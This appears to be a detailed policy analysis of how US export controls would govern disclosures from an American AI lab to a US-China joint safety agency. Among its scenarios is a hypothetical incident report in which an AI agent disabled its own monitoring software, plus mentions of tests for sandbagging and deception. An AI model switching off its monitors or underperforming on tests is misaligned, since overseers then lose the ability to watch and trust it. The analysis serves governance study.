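An IAEA inspector can therefore install many kinds of controlled American sensors in a Chinese nuclear plant without anyone applying for a licence. The joint agency would want much the same for monitoring devices in Chinese data centres, but the IAEA's terms would leave some gaps:

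- They cover goods and software but not technology. The IAEA can receive a controlled device under this exception but not its unpublished design.
- They exclude items on BIS's Very Sensitive List everywhere, and allow items on its Sensitive List only in Country Group A:5, which includes Austria but not China.
- They exclude many products with strong encryption. Exporters have to see whether a separate encryption exception applies.

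Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* (2023), only the part of GOV for the US government can cover AI chips going to China or their associated technology. The IAEA therefore could not use its own paragraph of GOV to take an H100 to Shanghai. In guidance from 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still told exporters of advanced computing items to apply for a licence unless one of the exceptions named in that provision was available.

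The exception restricts use of the IAEA's American equipment by nationals of Country Group E:1, but not by nationals of embargoed countries in general. E:1 contains countries that the US government says support terrorism, such as Iran. Their nationals need BIS's permission to use computers that American add-on electronics have boosted above a set processing speed. China is not in E:1, so this restriction doesn't apply to Chinese inspectors.

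The terms for inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague are much more generous, because they cover knowledge as well as goods and software. Exporters may send the OPCW goods and software for inspections, along with the technology for operating, maintaining and repairing them. Americans may also release controlled technology to inspectors during training or an inspection. Without a licence, a foreign inspector can look at controlled equipment in an American plant, and the plant's engineers can answer questions about it. The exception also lets inspectors later use abroad the experience they gained in the United States.

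China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and this part of the exception doesn't exclude Chinese inspectors. The main limits apply after the OPCW receives the material. It must keep "effective control" of it, and everyone involved must protect confidential business information. Inspectors can't use the exception to take samples collected in the United States out of the country. The restriction on E:1 nationals using enhanced computers also applies here.

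Under the same terms, a Chinese inspector from the joint agency could examine servers in Virginia and ask how a chip's monitoring feature worked. BIS would have to write a new provision, since the existing one names the OPCW and refers to inspections under the Convention. It would probably be reluctant, because no AI treaty yet sets out in detail what inspectors may see, as the Convention does, and because AI chip technology is among the things the US most wants to keep from China.

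The provision for the International Space Station is much narrower. It covers goods with the control number 9A004 that a supply mission needs within 45 days. Exporters may send them to launch sites in France, Japan, Kazakhstan or Russia, but not to nationals of E:1 countries or anyone on the Entity List. Separate sanctions on Russia may still stop a shipment. The provision shows that BIS is willing to make an exception for a joint project with a rival, but it would be a poor model for the joint agency because it doesn't cover technology.

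GOV also has a broad permission for "cooperating governments", mostly close US partners, plus Singapore and Taiwan. An international organisation qualifies if all its members are such governments, as the European Space Agency does. BIS says that the United Nations and the World Bank don't qualify because some of their members are not cooperating governments. China's membership would disqualify the joint agency for the same reason. An AI agency made up only of cooperating governments could receive many controlled items under this exception, so the other members would lose that access by admitting China.

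### What American officials can send and say

The most useful part of GOV for a joint agency is probably paragraph (b), which covers the US government's own work. A federal department may export items for its official use. It may also export them to carry out a US government programme with foreign governments or international organisations, if the programme is "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". The paragraph does not list any excluded countries for such programmes, but a note bars many items from reaching the military, police or intelligence services of E:1 and E:2 countries, such as Iran and Cuba.

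If the United States joined the agency under a law or treaty that authorised joint testing, a government tester could explain technology for developing intrusion software to a Chinese colleague in Vienna. An engineer who gave the same explanation on behalf of a private American laboratory would probably need a licence. BIS hasn't said what legal basis an AI programme would need. It has accepted the agreements that NASA makes with its partners under the Space Act, which suggests that a department might sometimes be able to rely on its existing powers instead of a treaty.

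The permission covers contractors who provide administrative, managerial, scientific or technical support, if they work in a government facility or under a federal employee's direct supervision. It doesn't cover Americans employed by the secretariat, because BIS says that international organisations to which the United States belongs are not US agencies. An American delegate could take household goods to Vienna under a separate provision for officials' personal effects, but would have to rely on the rule for official work to take controlled test equipment.

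The exception doesn't apply when a department acts as a "transmittal agent" for someone outside the government, so a laboratory couldn't email a controlled file to the Commerce Department and ask it to forward the file to Vienna. A government tester who used results from the laboratory's model to write a report for the joint programme would be in a stronger position, because the report would be the government's own work.

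The exception doesn't authorise an export that a statute forbids, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. An official who learned a laboratory's training methods during a test would generally need the laboratory's consent to share them. The entries for listed organisations also rarely allow exceptions, so an official who wanted to send unpublished safety code to Zhipu would normally need a licence.

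### Companies working for a US programme

A private laboratory can sometimes use the US government's exception when it supports a government programme. Its clearest route has four conditions:

1. The agreement with the foreign government or international organisation is already in force or in operation.
2. The head of the responsible US department, or someone that person designates, gives the company written authorisation. It must list the items, the recipients and any restrictions on releasing technology to foreigners.
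3. The company has a contract with a US department to provide the items.
4. BIS does not control the items for reasons connected with chemical or biological weapons.

This part of GOV would suit some of the joint agency's work well. The Commerce Department could hire an American company to supply monitoring devices for Chinese data centres, and authorise it to explain to named Chinese inspectors how the devices work. The devices could contain AI chips, because BIS's 2023 restrictions left this part of GOV available for chips going to China. But the fourth condition excludes the pathogen transcripts that biological testers would produce.

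Two other provisions are more open-ended. One covers technology that a company transfers under a contract with a US agency, if the contract provides for the transfer. It excludes some military technology but not biological technology, and it doesn't require the recipient to be the government, so a contract might provide for a release to the joint agency's testers. The other covers exports that the Defense or Energy Department requests or directs in writing. The Energy Department runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so it would be a natural partner for tests of whether models help with nuclear weapons. BIS probably didn't have an agency that includes China in mind when it wrote either provision, so a company should ask BIS for its view before relying on them.

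None of these permissions is secure, because BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice, and can stop a shipment already on its way. A company also can't use an exception if a party to the transaction is on BIS's Unverified List, which names organisations whose trustworthiness BIS has been unable to check.

### Applying for a licence

A laboratory that can't use an exemption applies to BIS for a licence, much as an employer does for a deemed export. If BIS and the Defense, State and Energy Departments disagree about an application, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to a more senior committee, which decides by majority vote, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President. So the Defense Department can't veto a licence on its own in the senior committee, though it can block an organisation's removal from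 the Entity List.

If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it tells the applicant why and normally allows 20 days for a reply. A licence usually lasts four years. It covers only the items, recipients and uses it describes, so the joint agency's American partners would each need their own. The secretariat could also apply for a licence to re-export material it had received, for example from Vienna to Beijing.

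When an exporter applies for a licence to send China an item controlled for national security reasons, BIS considers whether the export would help the Chinese military. BIS has separate review policies for AI chips and listed organisations. For example, it reviews applications for H200-class chips case by case, but applies a presumption of denial to Zhipu and the Beijing Academy. A laboratory could argue that a safety fix would protect Americans too, but the rules do not require BIS to give that argument special weight.

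Licence approval can depend heavily on politics. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark them "Approved, not shipped". *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports that the department cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. A president who wanted the joint agency to succeed could probably get its licences approved, but the next president could stop issuing them.

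Long waits for licences are common. Of the 31 companies in the US-China Business Council's July 2026 survey, 66% had licences pending beyond the 90-day limit and 31% had waited one to two years, according to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026). The council's report on the survey, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026), also describes unclear procedures and officials unwilling to engage with industry.

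Another small survey, run by CSIS, drew 31 responses from senior compliance staff at American technology firms. They reported that it had become harder to find out the status of their applications, which would matter a great deal to a testing team with a fixed schedule. BIS received an extra $44 million for fiscal year 2026, but that money was for enforcement, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

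### Conditions on a licence

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, which the company holding it must follow. A licence for the joint agency could name the testers who may read controlled transcripts, require them to read the transcripts in one room in Vienna, and forbid them to send copies to their governments. It could also exclude anyone still employed by a listed organisation and require a yearly report of every release. Conditions like these would address some of the Defense Department's likely objections, and China might accept them if they applied equally to American staff.

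Some conditions have little to do with security. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the easier review policy appears to be tied to chips that first enter the United States under a 25% tariff. If the joint agency wanted such chips for a testing centre in Shanghai, it might have to pay more for them or negotiate a tariff exemption.

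A testing centre in China could also ask to become a "validated end user". Under that programme, BIS approves a particular facility in advance, and exporters can then send it specified items without a new licence each time. This would suit a centre that needed regular deliveries of equipment. But BIS can revoke the status, as it did in 2025 for the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, which had received it in 2023. The two South Korean companies then had to apply for annual licences, which they received in December 2025. By August 2026 they were testing Chinese chipmaking tools, partly in case American spare parts stopped coming. An international centre that lost its status in the middle of a test might not have a substitute for the equipment it needed.

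### Routes open in December 2026

The joint agency could use several of these routes under current rules. The table applies if the United States has joined the agency lawfully and BIS has not issued a special order.

| Route | Open now? | What it could cover | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards exemption | Yes, for standards that the agency will publish | Ordinary unpublished safety code and engineering, even for listed organisations | Excludes chip layouts, pathogen technology and most hacking technology |
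| US officials' exception | Yes, if US law authorises the programme | Controlled equipment and technology for official joint work | Generally unavailable for listed organisations |
| Exception for companies supporting a US programme | Yes, with a contract and written authorisation | Monitoring devices and the technology behind them | The clearest route excludes items controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons |
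| Ordinary licence | Yes | Whatever BIS approves | Slow; BIS expects to refuse applications for most listed organisations |
| Validated end-user status | Possibly, for a centre in China | Regular deliveries of specified items | BIS can revoke it |
| Exception for cooperating governments | No, while China is a member | Many controlled items | Every member must be a cooperating government |
| Exceptions for treaty inspectors | No; BIS would have to write a new rule | Inspection equipment and, on the OPCW's terms, what inspectors see and hear | The present provisions name other organisations |

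The available exemptions and licences favour work led by the US government. Federal testers could share controlled technology with Chinese colleagues in an authorised programme, while an independent laboratory would need a government contract or a licence to do the same. China might object to an agency in which the US government decided case by case what American experts could disclose. The laboratories might also object, since they would have to put their staff under government supervision or sign federal contracts to participate fully.

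No exemption or licence reliably covers urgent private advice to a company on the Entity List, such as Zhipu. The standards exemption probably doesn't apply, licence exceptions aren't available, and BIS expects to refuse a licence.

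## Five disclosures tested against the rules

Suppose a laboratory in California wants to share five things with the joint agency:

1. **A published evaluation method.** The laboratory's public website has a paper and test code for checking whether a model deliberately does badly on tests.
2. **A confidential incident report.** An AI agent switched off the software that was monitoring it. The report gives the events and some test scores, but no technical detail.
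3. **Unpublished source code for a safeguard.** The code is a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents.
4. **A closed model.** The laboratory could hand over a copy of the weights, or keep them on its American servers and let people use the model remotely.
5. **Chip design details.** The agency wants to build a sealed monitor for data centres and needs the unpublished layout of an AI chip that the laboratory designed.

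Four Chinese citizens might receive the disclosures. The first is an official who represents China in Vienna and whose ministry is not on the Entity List. The second is a researcher on a two-year loan to the secretariat from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which is on the list and still employs her. The third is an analyst with a permanent job at the secretariat and no other employer. The fourth is an engineer who works for the laboratory in California on a work visa.

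Whether unpublished safety material needs a licence depends on both the material and the recipient. The safeguard code and the weights can go to a Chinese official without a licence, but not to a listed institute. The incident report can go to both without a licence, and the chip details can't go to either without one.

These results assume that the laboratory makes each disclosure itself, knows of no weapons or military-intelligence use, and has received no special order from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They also assume that nobody relies on the standards exemption or an authorised US government programme.

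### The published method and the incident report

The laboratory can send the published method to all four people. The EAR don't cover it, so neither nationality nor employer matters.

A conversation about the paper can disclose information that isn't in it. If the BAAI researcher asks why the test missed a problem in the laboratory's newest model, an engineer might answer with unpublished training details. That answer is a separate disclosure, and the laboratory would need a licence to make it.

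The incident report can also go to everyone, because it contains no information needed to build, run or repair a model. It might record that the agent disabled its monitor in 14 of 200 trials and that staff noticed after six hours.

The BAAI researcher's result could change if the author added that the laboratory stopped the behaviour by changing a particular reward late in training, and explained how. The report would then contain unpublished technology. The official, the analyst and the engineer could still read it without a licence, because technology of this kind is normally EAR99, but the BAAI researcher would need one because her employer's entry covers everything subject to the EAR.

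The laboratory should therefore put the events and scores in one file and the engineering details in another. It should also check any attached logs, since an agent's log may include the laboratory's own code.

A laboratory may have good reasons to withhold scores that it could lawfully send. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve sensitive security information that could leak to partners. A transcript from such a test might need a licence, but a bare score would not, even if a rival could use it to decide which model to try to steal.

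### Two people reading the same safeguard code

In a meeting room in Vienna, an engineer from the laboratory offers to take the official and the BAAI researcher through the filter's source code. Both are Chinese citizens and want to know how well the filter works.

The EAR cover the code because it is unpublished software. BIS has sent no special order about it. The code is EAR99, so the laboratory can generally send it to China without a licence, and the two readers' nationality is no obstacle.

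The result depends on each person's employer. The official's ministry is not on the Entity List, so the official can read the code. The researcher's employer, BAAI, is on the list. Under BIS's guidance about an employee on sabbatical, a release to the employee counts as a release to the organisation. The laboratory therefore needs a licence to share the code with the researcher, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial.

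The researcher could argue that she now works for the secretariat, but BAAI still employs her. If she had resigned from BAAI before joining the secretariat and no longer did any work for BAAI, she would be in the same position as the analyst and could read the code.

The engineer can still tell the researcher what the filter blocks and how often it fails, then open the code after she has left. If the group is drafting a filter test that it intends to publish, the standards exemption may let her stay when he opens it.

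The result for the official would change if he mentioned that BAAI would assess the filter for his ministry. A general worry that Chinese ministries consult Chinese institutes is much weaker evidence, but still a good reason to ask him who will read the file.

Encryption could also change the official's result, because any encryption tools that come with the filter may have their own control number. For certain encryption products that companies offer online, BIS lists precautions such as checking whether a download request comes from a foreign government's internet address. It also expects recipients to confirm that the software is not for a government user. A ministry official couldn't honestly confirm that, so the laboratory should remove the encryption tools or check their classification before sending him the filter.

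The analyst and the engineer in California can both read the filter code without a licence. The laboratory doesn't need to ask the engineer about family in China or how long he has lived in the United States, because EAR99 code could go to China anyway.

### The weights and remote access to the model

The results for a copy of the weights are the same as for the safeguard code. Closed weights have normally been EAR99 since BIS removed control number 4E091 in November 2026. The official, the analyst and the engineer can receive them without a licence, but the BAAI researcher can't.

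Calling the weights object code would probably not help her, even though BIS limits deemed exports and deemed re-exports to technology and source code. If the secretariat already had the weights and gave her a copy for BAAI's use, that would be an in-country transfer to a listed organisation, which also needs a licence.

BIS's older advisory opinions imply that using a model remotely on an American server is not an export, but the June 2026 order to Anthropic was based on the assumption that it is.

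For three of the four recipients, the laboratory doesn't need to resolve the dispute over whether remote use is an export. The official needs no licence either way, because even if remote use is an export, the item being used is EAR99 and can go to China without a licence. The same reasoning applies to the analyst and to the engineer in California.

This disagreement leaves it unsettled whether the BAAI researcher can put questions to the model from Vienna without a licence. She can if remote use is not an export. If it is, the laboratory needs a licence because it would be exporting an item to an employee of a listed organisation.

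The way she logs in could increase the legal risk. The older opinions don't protect a company that gives the user a software licence key. BIS describes such keys as ones that "allow users the ability to use" software, and gives them the same control number as the software. People who use a hosted model through their own programs usually receive an access key, a string of characters that identifies them to the company. An access key may be just a kind of password, but BIS's description is broad enough for the agency to argue that it is a software key. An ordinary website account would be somewhat safer, although it would not settle the larger question.

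Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that previously gave Chinese companies remote access. Those assertions concern chips, not models, but they suggest that a company can't safely assume BIS will always read its older rules generously.

A careful laboratory would keep the BAAI researcher away from the model and let an American colleague run the test. The researcher could suggest which abilities to examine, and the colleague could choose the questions and give her the scores.

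For all four recipients, an answer that contained controlled pathogen technology could still need a licence of its own.

### Chip details for a sealed monitor

The agency wants to put a security processor and an AI chip in the same sealed box so the processor can check what the chip is doing. Its engineers need to know how to connect the two, so they ask the laboratory for the chip's layout.

These results apply to an unpublished drawing of the parts that make the chip fast enough to need a licence. The drawing is technology under control number 3E001. If published instructions were enough, the laboratory could send them to all four recipients.

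The official needs a licence because he would receive the drawing for a ministry in Beijing. BIS excludes deemed re-exports from its licence requirements for AI chip technology, but that exclusion concerns the nationality of the person who receives the information, in this case a Chinese national in Vienna. It doesn't cover an export to a Chinese ministry, and a delegate who can't report to his ministry has little use for the drawing.

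The BAAI researcher also needs a licence. Organisations on the Entity List are subject to a separate licence requirement, which would still apply even if the exclusion removed the chip controls.

The results for the analyst and the engineer depend on whether the exclusion still applies after the November rule. If it does, as seems probable, the engineer could study the drawing in California without a licence, and the analyst could study it in Vienna if the secretariat had lawfully received it for its own use. The laboratory should treat both results as unsettled until it has checked the current wording of section 742.6 and classified the drawing.

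The laboratory should also agree with the secretariat on who does the checking. In an example from BIS, a foreign firm that employs someone from a third country has to obtain any deemed re-export licence it needs before it shows that person the technology. In Vienna this responsibility would fall on the secretariat, but the laboratory should still ask who will see the drawing.

A detailed chip drawing for a verification device is the most tightly controlled of the five disclosures, which is awkward for an agency that has to verify what its members do. Yet Bucknall and colleagues consider verification mechanisms and shared protocols the two areas of AI safety research that may be best suited to cooperation between rivals.

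The controls are looser on some material that could do more to strengthen a rival's models. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety methods also improve performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Unpublished details of such a method are normally EAR99, so the laboratory could send them to the official without a licence, even though they might help a Chinese company build a better model.

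Instead of the drawing, the laboratory could offer a design for a monitor that uses only the chip's published connections. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The monitor could likewise be explained without revealing sensitive information about the chip. But a dishonest operator could fool it more easily than a monitor built into the chip, so the agency would be giving up some security to avoid the licence.

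### The results

The closed model has two rows in the table because handing over the weights and giving remote access have different results.

| Disclosure | Ministry official in Vienna | Researcher seconded from BAAI | Chinese analyst on the agency's staff | Chinese engineer in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation method | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Incident report with scores but no technical detail | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
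| Unpublished safeguard source code | No licence | Licence needed | No licence | No licence |
| Closed model: copy of the weights | No licence | Licence needed | No licence | No licence |
| Closed model: remote access | No licence | Unsettled | No licence | No licence |
| Chip layout for the inspection device | Licence needed | Licence needed | Unsettled (probably no licence) | Unsettled (probably no licence) |

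Of the five disclosures, only the chip layout causes difficulty for anyone other than the BAAI researcher. An agency that kept listed organisations' employees out of its technical meetings could therefore share most safety material under the current rules. But that would exclude some of the people who know most about China's models.

"No licence" means only that BIS's rules don't require one. The laboratory may still have promised its chip supplier or an investor to keep the material secret, and giving any government a copy of its best model's weights would be commercially reckless.

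### What a letter or a new listing would change

BIS could change six of these results within hours by sending a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026. If the letter had the same terms, the laboratory would need a licence to give the weights to the official, the analyst or the engineer in California.

A letter requiring a licence for every export of the model would unsettle the same three people's results for remote access. At present it doesn't matter whether remote use is an export, because the model is EAR99 and can go to China either way. Under the letter, that question would decide all three results. The laboratory would probably cut off everyone's remote access before the legal question was resolved.

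A letter about the models would not affect the safeguard code unless BIS named the code too. BIS could not use a letter to require an export licence for the published method or the incident report, because both are outside the EAR.

The agency might be able to continue with a different model. Anthropic said the June order did not affect access to its other models. A joint team that was testing one of the two restricted models could have switched that night, although its earlier scores might have been of little use in assessing the replacement.

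The end of an order would be harder to plan for. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's national security concern, so the company could not tell from it what would satisfy the government. Commerce lifted the restrictions after reviewing those concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). By then the order had lasted 18 days, long enough to ruin many pre-release tests.

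A new Entity List entry would affect the listed organisation's employees instead of a particular model. If BIS listed the official's ministry for all items, his results would match the BAAI researcher's. The laboratory would need a licence to give him the safeguard code or the weights, and the legal status of his remote access would become unsettled. The analyst and the engineer would be unaffected unless they also worked for a listed organisation, for example by teaching part-time at a listed university.

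A listing can affect software that the laboratory has already sent lawfully. Suppose the laboratory gives an unlisted Shanghai institute a testing program that stops working each year unless the laboratory sends a new key. BIS lists the institute in March, and the key expires in June. Under BIS's rule on software keys, the laboratory needs a licence to send the new key, even though it needed none to send the program. It also needs a licence to send an updated version. The earlier transfer remains lawful, but the institute may be unable to use the program.

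The chip results could also change for other members of the agency. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips and related technology going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) saw a risk of diversion to China. A Brazilian delegate who wanted the chip layout might therefore need a licence. According to BIS, the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. If Commerce added Austria, the laboratory might need a licence even to send the layout to the secretariat.

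BIS could also put closed weights back on the control list, but a permanent control might face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections either way. A court case would take at least months, and the international agency would have to work without the weights during that time.

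The laboratory can change some of these results by publishing the material. If it posts the safeguard code on a public website without restrictions, it can give the same code to the BAAI researcher that afternoon. It could do the same with the weights, but Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights. That is a lot to give up to avoid one licence application. Publishing the filter code also carries a risk, because attackers could study it to find questions that it misses.

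### Signs that someone has shared too much

An unrecorded recipient is probably the clearest warning sign. The secretariat's list for a video briefing has eleven names, but the call log shows twelve connections. The extra person may be an interpreter from the ministry or a colleague of the BAAI researcher. The laboratory can't apply the rules until it knows who that person works for, so it should pause the technical part of the briefing and ask. Shared logins cause the same problem but are harder to notice, because the records show one approved user however many people use the account.

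Suppose the laboratory sends the safeguard code to the official, and a week later someone at BAAI emails with a question about line 340. The laboratory may have done nothing wrong when it sent the code. But it now has strong evidence that the ministry passes on what it receives, so it should not send the next version until it finds out what happened. The engineer should not answer the question either, because a reply could be a second unlicensed release.

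Files can also change after someone has approved them. An incident report that was harmless in its first version may gain an appendix with the code that fixed the fault. The laboratory should approve a particular version and check the file again whenever somebody adds technical material.

Automated tools need a separate check. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look at model names, routing rules and "fallback behavior", which is what a program does when its usual model is unavailable. A joint testing program might switch to a restricted model when its usual one fails, without anyone on the team noticing. The firm also advised checking whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model.

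If the laboratory finds a mistake, it should stop access before working out the legal position. It should keep the recipient list, the exact file and a record of when access ended. Greenberg Traurig recommends keeping records of when a company suspended access and which model it used instead. Such records would also help the secretariat show its other members that it had applied the same rules to everyone.

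### Signs that someone has shared too little

Refusing to share what is already public is the most obvious way to be too cautious. The BAAI researcher asks for the evaluation paper, and the laboratory's compliance office blocks the email because BAAI is on the Entity List. The refusal protects nothing, because she can download the same paper from the laboratory's website, and it gives Chinese members a reason to doubt that the Americans are cooperating in good faith.

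Such refusals are likely when staff check the recipient before they check the document. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidance that asks academics to check their collaborators and institutions against sanctions lists and to consult BIS's control list. These checks are sensible, but the Entity List doesn't stop the laboratory from sending the BAAI researcher a public paper, so the compliance office should first ask whether anyone can download the file.

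An outdated copy of the regulations can also lead to a needless refusal. BIS's text from April 2026 still contains the control on model weights, so a lawyer who relied on it in December would tell the laboratory to apply for a licence that no longer exists. Anyone who refuses a request should write down the rule and the date of the text, so that a colleague can check both.

If the laboratory needs a licence for the BAAI researcher, a nervous manager might remove every Chinese citizen from the project, including the engineer in California who wrote half of the filter. The EAR don't require that, and it may violate American discrimination law. To justify a refusal, the manager should be able to name the item, the recipient's employer and the rule that makes a licence necessary. A refusal should be reviewed if the only reason on file is "China".

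## Changing the rules or designing the agency around them

The joint agency could do much of its work under the present rules if its founders planned around those rules. Some work, especially privately advising a listed developer such as Zhipu about a dangerous flaw in its model, would still need a change in US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could make several of the possible changes itself within weeks, and could reverse most of them as quickly.

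### Designs that need no change in law

The simplest design is for the agency to publish everything it shares. The EAR don't cover published material, so the secretariat wouldn't have to check anyone's nationality or employer, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) could take part on the same terms as everyone else. But the agency couldn't handle anything that is dangerous to publish.

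Publication suits inspection equipment particularly well. Bucknall and colleagues warn that rivals who develop verification tools together may hide backdoors in them and later fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Because both governments have to trust the equipment, this approach would be useful even if export law didn't exist.

The agency could also have each country test its own models and exchange only the results. Scores and plain accounts of failures are not technology under the EAR, so they can go to every member and to listed institutes. No Chinese tester would need access to an American model, and an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 couldn't break up a joint team halfway through a test. But members would have to trust each other's results. A government that wanted to hide a dangerous ability could test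 for it carelessly or leave out the result.

Shared testing tools would help a little. In a pilot exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used testing software from two of its members, Britain and Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues also describe research on audits whose results an outsider can verify. Even with better tools, self-testing would be lopsided, because American testers can check China's results by downloading an open-weight Chinese model, but Chinese testers can't download a closed American one.

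If members wanted joint technical sessions, they could restrict who attends. China would send officials from ministries that are not on the Entity List, and employees of listed institutes would join only the sessions on published work, scores and incident reports. American engineers would then need no licence to show the officials safeguard code and explain failures. But the officials might struggle to follow the engineering without BAAI's specialists, and China might refuse to choose its representatives according to an American list.

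The most sensitive work, such as tests that produce controlled pathogen technology, could go to a smaller group of governments that excludes China. The group could use the licence exception for cooperating governments, but it would probably have to be separate from the joint agency, since a committee of the agency would still belong to an organisation that includes China. Even a group of friendly countries might not qualify for the exception. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, for example, includes Kenya, which is not a cooperating government, so the American members would have to deal with the other governments individually.

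China would receive the smaller group's conclusions but couldn't check them. It might accept this for biological and nuclear tests, where it would want to keep its own results from the Americans, but would be less likely to accept it for tests of whether models deceive their developers.

### Changes that BIS or Congress could make

BIS could write a licence exception for the joint agency, modelled on its exceptions for nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors. It could do this without a vote in Congress, and the 2018 Act exempts it from the usual duty to invite public comments before changing a rule. An exception would help most with controlled material, such as monitoring devices and what inspectors see in an American data centre. It wouldn't cover BAAI or Zhipu unless BIS also changed their entries, because exceptions normally don't apply to listed organisations.

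A general licence could cover listed organisations directly. BIS grants this kind of permission to everyone who meets its terms, and the licence can name listed organisations as recipients. The temporary general licence that BIS issued for Huawei in May 2019 covered 5G standards and also let Americans tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment. BIS issued the licence for 90 days and kept extending it until August 2020. It then kept a narrower permission for security research critical to keeping existing networks running.

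A general licence for AI safety could follow that model. It might let an American laboratory tell a Chinese developer about a dangerous failure in the developer's model and explain how to fix it, as long as the laboratory sent BIS a copy within a few days. BIS would have to define the permitted information carefully, because a licence covering anything shared "for safety purposes" would let a laboratory send almost any method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. A short list would be easier to enforce. It could include test questions, filters for dangerous requests, and repairs for specified failures.

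The committee that runs the Entity List could instead amend the entries for BAAI or Zhipu without removing either organisation. For some Chinese organisations listed over abuses in Xinjiang, BIS considers licence applications case by case if the items are needed to detect, identify and treat infectious disease, but expects to refuse most other applications. A similar clause for AI safeguards would improve a laboratory's chances of getting a licence, though the laboratory would still have to wait for one. Excluding defined safety information from the entry would avoid the wait.

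The committee's unanimity rule would make an amendment hard to get, but it might also protect the amendment from later reversal, because the rule appears to apply to tightening an entry too. A department that lost the argument could still appeal to the President.

A treaty with an implementing law would be the hardest change and probably the most durable. Two thirds of the Senate would have to approve the treaty, and both houses of Congress would have to pass the law. A treaty alone might not change the rules for private companies, because many treaties aren't enforceable in American courts until Congress implements them. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing law until October 1998. That law lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and Congress would probably insist that the President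 have the same power over inspections of AI data centres.

The United States can leave even a treaty quickly. In November 2020, without a vote in Congress, it left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. An implementing law for the joint agency would remain in force until Congress repealed it, but it would be of little use if the President had already withdrawn the country from the agency.

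| Change | Who can make it | How it could end | Would it reach BAAI and Zhipu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence exception for the agency | BIS | BIS can revoke it without notice | Only if their entries allowed it |
| General licence for defined safety information | BIS | It expires, or BIS revokes it | Yes, if it named them |
| Amended Entity List entries | The End-User Review Committee, unanimously | The committee or the President tightens them again | Yes |
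| Treaty and implementing law | The President, two thirds of the Senate and both houses of Congress | The President withdraws, or Congress repeals the law | Only if the law provided for it |

A general licence looks like the best first step for urgent advice to a listed developer. BIS could issue one for 90 days, read what the laboratories had sent under it and decide whether to renew it.

### How Bucknall and colleagues rate the risks

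Whether the US government should loosen the rules depends partly on what a rival could gain from safety research. Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas where cooperation had begun or prominent groups had called for it. These were verification (checking claims about AI systems or the hardware they run on), protocols (written procedures, such as safety frameworks and incident-reporting standards), infrastructure (including shared computers and testing software), and evaluations (tests of what models can do and how safe they are).

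For each area, the researchers considered four risks: cooperation could advance AI abilities in general, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
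| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly codify what everyone already knows. Shared computers are riskier because a partner could use them for harmful projects or tamper with them. Evaluations are riskier than they may seem because testers need techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model, and developers can use the same techniques. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks.

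These ratings are the judgement of 22 authors, who support them with examples but no measurements. The ratings don't estimate the benefits of cooperation, and each covers a wide range of work. For example, Bucknall and colleagues say that testing a model for false or biased content reveals much less than testing its hacking abilities. Some of the authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Western and Chinese scientists, so they may favour cooperation more than the average security official does. But the paper explains each rating, so sceptics can see where they disagree.

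Researchers in the United States and China already work together on AI more than those in any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, though most American safety research still has no foreign co-author.

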